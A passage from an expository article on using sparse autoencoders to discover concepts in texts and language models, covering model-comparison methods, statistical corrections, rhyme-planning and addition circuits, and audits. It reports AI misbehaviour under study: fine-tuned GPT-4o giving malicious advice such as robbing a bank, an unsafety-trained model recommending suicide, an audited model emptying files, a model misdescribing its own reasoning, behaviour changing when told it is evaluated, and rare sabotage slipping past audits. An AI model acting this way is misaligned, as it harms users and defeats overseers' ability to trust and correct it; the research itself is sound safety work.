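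Experiments provide better evidence. On the reviews, the researchers generated ten descriptions for each of 20 latents and compared the most and least accurate ones. Concepts from the most accurate descriptions explained 76% of the variation in ratings, compared with 61% for the least accurate. For one latent, the better description was about disputes over billing or refunds, and this concept alone explained 10% of the variation. The worse description, about a restaurant trying to respond to a complaint, had no significant link to the rating. A latent with many gaps can therefore still lead to a discovery, but a vague description can sometimes prevent one.

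### Comparing what models write

The outcome to predict can also be the source of a text, such as which language model wrote it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares language models by their answers in this way. A single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the texts, and an SAE with about 65,000 latents records which concepts are active in each. The method needs only the reader's internals, so the answers can come from models whose internals only the developer can see. Two of the paper's co-authors, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the DeepMind post that gave SAEs a lower priority.

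To compare two sets of answers, the researchers count how many answers in each set activate each latent and keep up to 200 latents whose counts differ most. A language model rewrites the descriptions of these latents and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model then judges every answer against every hypothesis, so here too the final score doesn't depend on the latents.

In the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the answers directly. It lists the differences between the models' answers to each prompt, and then either it summarises the lists or a clustering algorithm groups them, again into at most ten hypotheses. The results were as follows:

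| Comparison | Result for the SAE |
|---|---|
| One model against nine others | Larger differences, and more of its hypotheses held up |
| Fine-tuned model against its original; answers with and without a system prompt | Larger differences on average, but similar shares of hypotheses held up |
| Cost, counted in tokens | Language-model baselines cost 2 to 8 times as much |
| Level of description | More specific, such as asking a clarifying question; the baseline noticed broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning |

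In one comparison, xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the prompt 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models, and invited further interaction 46 points more often. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more formal definitions when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated. The SAE's cost advantage is largest when comparing many models, because researchers can reuse each model's recorded latents, while the baseline must reread the answers for every comparison.

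The last row of the table matters for auditing, because an auditor who wants to know whether a new model reasons badly might learn more from the language model that reads the answers. Jiang and colleagues score each hypothesis by how much more often it holds in one set than in the other, which rewards common habits of style. They also consider only latents whose frequency differs by more than 3 percentage points. If a model sabotaged 1% of its tasks, the sabotage would probably never reach the list of hypotheses, however serious it was.

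The choice of SAE is another limit. Goodfire, the company that released it, had removed a significant portion of the latents for harmful concepts, which are among those an auditor would most want. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be why about 4,000 latents had no description.

The researchers also looked for concepts that occur together unexpectedly within a single collection. For each pair of latents they computed the normalised pointwise mutual information:

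$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts that activate latent $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share that activate both $i$ and $j$. The measure is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always appear together. To exclude obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers kept only high-scoring pairs whose descriptions had little in common. As a test, they planted ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE recovered the combinations. A language model that read all the texts found them in some orderings and missed them in others.

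The same search found a real pattern in the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model. Maths prompts with lists tended to occur with "hope" in the answers, because many of those answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline missed this. The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu had learned to use the phrase. It was especially likely to do so when a problem had several parts and a character in it, even in some coding problems. A count of repeated phrases would probably have found the phrase too, though perhaps not the kind of prompt that triggers it.

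The researchers also compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Later models gave more nuanced answers that weighed trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onwards they began to offer personalised follow-ups. When asked to play a character, newer models also treated objects as people more often, and GPT-5 almost always did. The preference data in which toxic answers often won is similar, with people's choices as the outcome.

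One of their tests covers known concepts for which the user has no labelled examples, the case Marks thought most valuable. Given a description such as "model stuck in repetitive loop", the researchers ranked texts using the latents whose descriptions matched it. The SAE matched or beat ordinary text embeddings on most of their collections. For that description, embeddings tended to return texts about repetitive loops, while the SAE returned texts that repeated in a loop. Combining the SAE with the best embedding method worked better than either alone.

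### Predictive concepts that teach little

An investigator may learn nothing from a concept that passes the test. The SAE's 15 significant concepts for congressional speeches included criticism of Republican leadership or policies, which predicted that the speaker was a Democrat, and the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which predicted a Republican. Republicans controlled the Senate at the time, and majority-party senators run its daily business and make many such requests, so the phrase reflects which party ran the chamber more than what the parties believed.

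*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) modifies the method to deal with such cases. Any statistical model can select the latents in the second step, so a researcher can choose one that holds other facts about each text constant. For the speeches, that might mean comparing only senators who had the same role in running the chamber. The researcher has to know which facts to hold constant, so this removes only explanations that somebody has already suspected.

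The count of significant concepts can also include near-repetitions. Movva and colleagues intended their regression to penalise redundancy, since two concepts that mark the same texts should compete for the same weight. Yet six of the 15 significant concepts for restaurant reviews concerned service or staff behaviour, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and complaints about rude or unprofessional staff. With 10,000 held-out reviews, even a small difference between two such concepts can make both significant.

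Most of the concepts in these experiments were familiar ones, such as rude staff or the national debt, that people could have listed without suspecting they mattered. The SAE showed which ones mattered, quickly and for little money. Movva and colleagues estimate that running NLParam or HypoGeniC on all 200,000 reviews would take 78 hours and cost more than $500, because these methods have a language model check every hypothesis against every training text. The SAE took about 20 minutes and cost about a dollar. Probes trained on generated examples would also avoid most of that time and expense, but none of these comparisons included them.

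### How many guesses each method gets

The more hypotheses a method submits, the more likely it is that some will look significant by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, so the number each method submits can affect which one wins. Suppose method A proposes eight strong concepts, each with $p = 0.00001$ on held-out texts. Method B proposes four equally strong ones and 12 weaker ones with $p = 0.001$. Any further concepts from either method are noise and fail the test. Both submit their best concepts first. If each submits 16 hypotheses and the uncorrected threshold is 0.05, B wins with 16 significant concepts to A's eight. If each submits 100, the corrected threshold falls to 0.0005, B's weaker concepts fail, and A wins by eight to four.

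| Hypotheses allowed | Threshold for each | A's discoveries | B's discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 8 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 8 | 4 |

The two methods tie with five guesses, B wins with 20 and A wins with 100, so the ranking depends on how many guesses are allowed. Movva and colleagues used 20 concepts for every method in their main comparison. When they tested 100 SAE concepts for the speeches, 33 were significant, so the number of discoveries more than doubled while the success rate fell from 75% to 33%. They didn't report baseline results for 100 concepts.

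Unlike a count, an average can reward a method for reporting fewer concepts. Jiang and colleagues allowed up to ten hypotheses and compared the average size of the differences found. A method that finds differences of 40, 30, 10 and 6 points averages 21.5, but it could raise that to 35 by leaving out the last two. Reporting results at several limits on the number of hypotheses would show whether a method is better at finding a few strong concepts or many weaker ones.

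Movva and colleagues corrected for only 20 tests on the speeches, even though the regression had chosen those 20 from 4,096 latents. This is legitimate because the regression chose them using different texts from those in the final test. But it requires enough data to split between selection and testing, and a researcher in economics may have only a few hundred survey answers.

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, proposes a method for that situation. It tests all the latents of a pretrained SAE, about 10,000 of them, on the same texts. A Bonferroni correction would then demand $p < 0.000005$, which small datasets rarely reach. Carlson instead limits the chance of making $k$ or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses $k$. The simplest rule of this kind uses the threshold $k\alpha/m$ for $m$ tests. The expected number of false discoveries is then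 at most $k\alpha$, so the chance of $k$ or more is at most

$$\frac{k\alpha}{k} = \alpha$$

With $k = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is ten times looser than Bonferroni's, and the researcher accepts that up to nine of the discoveries may be false. Carlson's procedure makes more discoveries than this simple rule would, because it estimates from the data how the latents vary together instead of assuming the worst case.

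Carlson reanalysed three economics studies, including an experiment on how access to an AI system changes professional writing, and reports that the method reproduced some of the published findings, refined others and added new ones. The method also gives researchers less room to pick concepts that support the conclusion they favour, because the SAE supplies the list of concepts and researchers can commit to a particular SAE before seeing the data.

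But Carlson's method tests the latent itself and describes it only afterwards. An unreliable latent can therefore do more harm than in Movva and colleagues' procedure, because the method may find a real difference between two groups but describe it wrongly. Carlson scores each description on held-out texts, which should catch the worst cases.

Carlson also argues that researchers would gain little by trying several SAEs until one gave the result they wanted, because different SAEs tend to learn some of the same concepts. Choi and colleagues measured differences between training runs that make this doubtful, at least for the rarer concepts.

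## Discoveries in real models, where nobody holds the answer

Researchers looking for concepts that predict clicks can check those concepts against the clicks, and people who plant a behaviour in a model know what they planted. Someone who searches an ordinary model for whatever may be there has neither check. Beattie and colleagues said they tested SAEs on known traits because a new finding has no right answer to compare it with. Yet defenders of SAEs care most about open-ended searches. One of the two main successes that Peng and colleagues cite is such a search, in which Anthropic researchers studied how a model writes rhymes and adds numbers.

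### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They used a 30-million-latent cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents learn to imitate the computations of the model's neurons. For each prompt, they graphed the active latents and how strongly each contributed to the others and to the next word. They then pruned the graph, interpreted the remaining latents and grouped similar ones by hand.

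One prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Latents for words that rhyme with "it" had activated them. The "rabbit" latents also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, through latents for comparisons. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and then looking for a word that rhymed and made sense.

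To check this, the researchers changed the latents and let the model write. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line often ended in "habit" instead, with different wording leading up to it. They also suppressed both words and strengthened a latent for "green", at one position in the text at a time, and the final word changed only when they did this at the line break. Finally, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of them. The changes to the rest of the line and the fact that the intervention worked only at the line break are better evidence of planning than the new final word alone, because a strong enough intervention might force a word out of a model that doesn't plan.

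"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports latents for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Either the dictionary lacked latents for the planned words in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan, and the evidence did not show which.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested the same idea without a dictionary. They point out that outsiders can't reproduce the original finding because the model is closed, and that training a cross-layer transcoder takes days on an expensive processor even for a modest model. Their method needs only average activations. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and had a language model write 105 first lines for each. To push a poem from "-ing" towards "-ight", they averaged the activations at the end of 85 lines from each family and subtracted the "-ing" average from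 the "-ight" average. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the activation at a single token near the end of the first line. Without the added vector, Gemma-2-9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With it, the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To check that the middle of the line also depended on the plan, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word again. It chose a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, although there was no longer a first line to rhyme with. This held in all 23 open models they tested, which ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models chose a word from the intended family about as often for steered lines as for unsteered ones.

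A simple method confirmed the finding in far more models than the dictionary had covered. It also corrected a detail by showing that steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, while steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

As with the full stops in the ChatGPT texts, however, the simple method was used second. Maar and colleagues were testing an earlier result, from a paper that one of them, Callum McDougall, had co-written, so they already knew which behaviour to study and where in the text to intervene. But the general idea that language models plan didn't require a dictionary, because earlier studies had reported signs of it. A researcher who took those studies seriously could have tried rhymes and averages first.

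### Adding two numbers

The addition case is harder to guess in advance. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along parallel routes. One combines the rough sizes of the numbers to get a sum near 92. Another combines the last digits, using a latent for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, to get a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, so an auditor who relied on its explanation would have been misled about the mechanism.

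The researchers then looked at other texts that activated the latent for 6 and 9. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which the model had to predict minute 45. A period had begun at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the latent with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

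This is the study's most convincing single test, because the hypothesis came from simple arithmetic and the test used a bibliography. The latent's use in dating citations is also a clear example of an unlisted concept.

Some of the result was predictable, though. Suppose a unit reads two numbers separately, adds up its inputs and is active when the total $f$ is above zero. Then for any two pairs of numbers,

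$$f(6,9) + f(7,8) = f(6,8) + f(7,9)$$

If the unit is active for both sums on the left, which end in 5, it must also be active for at least one on the right, which end in 4 and 6. So no single unit of this kind can detect "the sum ends in 5" directly, and the model needs an intermediate step. Earlier work on individual neurons had also found that language models add by combining rough sizes with remainders. The dictionary showed what the intermediate steps were and where else the model used them.

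### Comparing a model before and after training

An investigator who has an earlier version of the model can narrow the search considerably by looking only for what changed. OpenAI researchers did this to study a puzzling effect that Betley and colleagues had reported in 2025 and named emergent misalignment. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on bad advice had the same effect. A model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

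They looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for part of its pretraining text.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts known to bring out the bad behaviour, and ranked the latents by how much their average value had risen, $\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{before}}$.
3. They strengthened each of the top 1,000 latents in the original model and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.
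4. They read the texts that activated those ten.

The most powerful latent responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm, including long sarcastic passages of bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model also picks up their other behavior.

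The researchers chose the ten latents because they caused misbehaviour, so showing that they cause it proves little. Other tests were less circular. Weakening the latents in the fine-tuned models reduced the misbehaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona latent in the original model made it better at predicting the bad-advice datasets and worse at predicting almost all of the good ones, as the explanation implies. That latent also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts.

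Wang and colleagues call their search "(unfairly) advantaged" because it began with prompts known to reveal the problem, so they repeated the ranking on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, without those prompts.

| Latent | Rank using the 44 prompts | Rank using only the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
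| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

The four latents that mattered most were among the top 100 of 2.1 million, so an auditor who knew nothing about the problem could have found them by reading 100 descriptions. It is less clear whether she would have recognised them as the important ones. Testing for importance by strengthening each latent and measuring the damage requires a way to measure damage, and Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well a search without one would do at that step.

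They list other reasons why their case was easy. The bad behaviour was frequent, an automated grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so misaligned concepts were likely to be among the biggest changes. In the same project, they unexpectedly found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked about ordinary problems. They noticed this from the model's answers, not from its latents.

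Simpler methods also worked here. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs got them results faster than simpler ways of working with activations, but they are recalling their experience and did not measure the difference. They also describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted the average activation for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made a good model misbehave, and removing it from many different misaligned models improved them. This method needs answers already sorted into good and bad, and it doesn't describe the direction it finds. The SAE suggested what the direction meant.

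Two papers add controls that the original comparison lacked. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares the misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter cancel out. People still choose the final latents by reading their descriptions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares their effects with those of random directions. This better tests whether the persona causes the misbehaviour or is only a sign of it. This paper and the work by Soligo and colleagues together make it unlikely that the persona is a product of one dictionary.

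### Audits before release

Developers' audits of new models come closest to a real search for unknown problems. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, people used latents to find transcripts, such as the one in which the model emptied files, and the transcripts showed what it had done. The auditors therefore didn't have to trust the latents, and neither do researchers who annotate headlines afterwards.

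But a transcript can't show why a model acted as it did. Claims about causes need interventions, and the results can contradict the obvious interpretation of a latent, as they did for the "unsafe and risky code" latent.

The auditors used SAE latents, probes and transcript reading together, which is sensible but makes it hard to tell what each one added.

An audit that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say their method may "get lucky" but would very likely miss important computations. They think that finding no problem in a model should only slightly reduce suspicion that it is dangerous.

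### Checks that can replace a right answer

Without a known answer, a finding depends on the checks that researchers run afterwards.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen or weaken the latent | The latent affects behaviour | Whether its description explains the effect |
| Experiment outside the model | The predicted fact is true | Whether the model uses that fact |
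| Write predictions down beforehand | Nobody fitted the story to the result | Whether the predictions were hard to get right |
| Give the problem to a second team without the tool | What the tool added | How much was due to the teams' skill |

Researchers in all three projects intervened on latents. Lindsey and colleagues point out a pitfall in this method. They hold the model's activations fixed up to a certain layer, so some of the effects they measure before that layer have to agree with their graph. They therefore rely most on changes in what the model writes.

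When a model is about something in nature, researchers can test a finding with an experiment outside the model. Peng and colleagues mention SAEs trained on protein models, which are language models for amino acid sequences. Some latents predicted properties such as how well a protein withstands heat. A laboratory could make a protein that the latent marks as stable and heat it to test the prediction. That would be a stronger check than asking whether a description sounds right, and it wouldn't depend on anyone's view of what the latent means. But Peng and colleagues describe these results as hypotheses about how a protein's structure determines its function, so they don't yet count as confirmed discoveries.

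Researchers less often state their predictions beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped their latents before measuring the effects of changing them, which is a partial safeguard, but they did not register their hypotheses in advance. The most important question here is whether they would have guessed the mechanisms without the tool. They made no blinded comparison to test this and say only that their "subjective answer is yes".

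None of these projects gave the same problem to a second team that didn't have the tool and didn't know the result. Maar and colleagues did not have the dictionary, but they knew the result.

### The missing denominator

Published successes alone don't give a method's success rate. Readers learn that a tool found a model planning its rhymes, but not how many searches found nothing, how many proposed explanations failed their checks, or how much there was to find.

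Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about the first of these. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They also say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours. If the failures take as long, each success takes four to eight hours, not counting follow-up experiments or training the dictionary. That may still be a modest amount of work, but it is four times the figure based on the successes alone.

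Two searches of the same model would allow an estimate of what both overlooked, by the fish-counting method that applies to two SAE training runs. Suppose one method confirms 40 concepts, another confirms 30, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is then:

$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different concepts, so about ten remain that both methods missed.

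As with the training runs, the estimate is too low if both methods find the same easy concepts, and the error can be large. Suppose there are really 100 concepts, half easy to find and half hard. The first method finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the second finds 56% and 4%. The methods are independent within each group.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the model | 50 | 50 | 100 |
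| Confirmed by the first method | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Confirmed by the second method | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Confirmed by both, on average | 19.6 | 0.2 | about 20 |
| Missed by both, on average | 6.6 | 43.2 | about 50 |

The researchers would see the same 40, 30 and 20 and again estimate 60 concepts, ten of them still missing. In fact 50 are missing, nearly all of them hard ones.

Methods for studying language models share blind spots. An SAE and a language model that lists its own guesses both tend to miss rare concepts and regularities that have no name. If the same researchers run both searches, they will probably choose the same prompts. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum, provided that the confirmed concepts are real and the teams worked separately. If the teams had divided the work, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. For example, the formula would give 120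 with only ten concepts in common.

The published cases don't include the two lists needed for this calculation. The study of rhymes in 23 models doesn't count as a second search, because Maar and colleagues were looking for something the first team had already reported.
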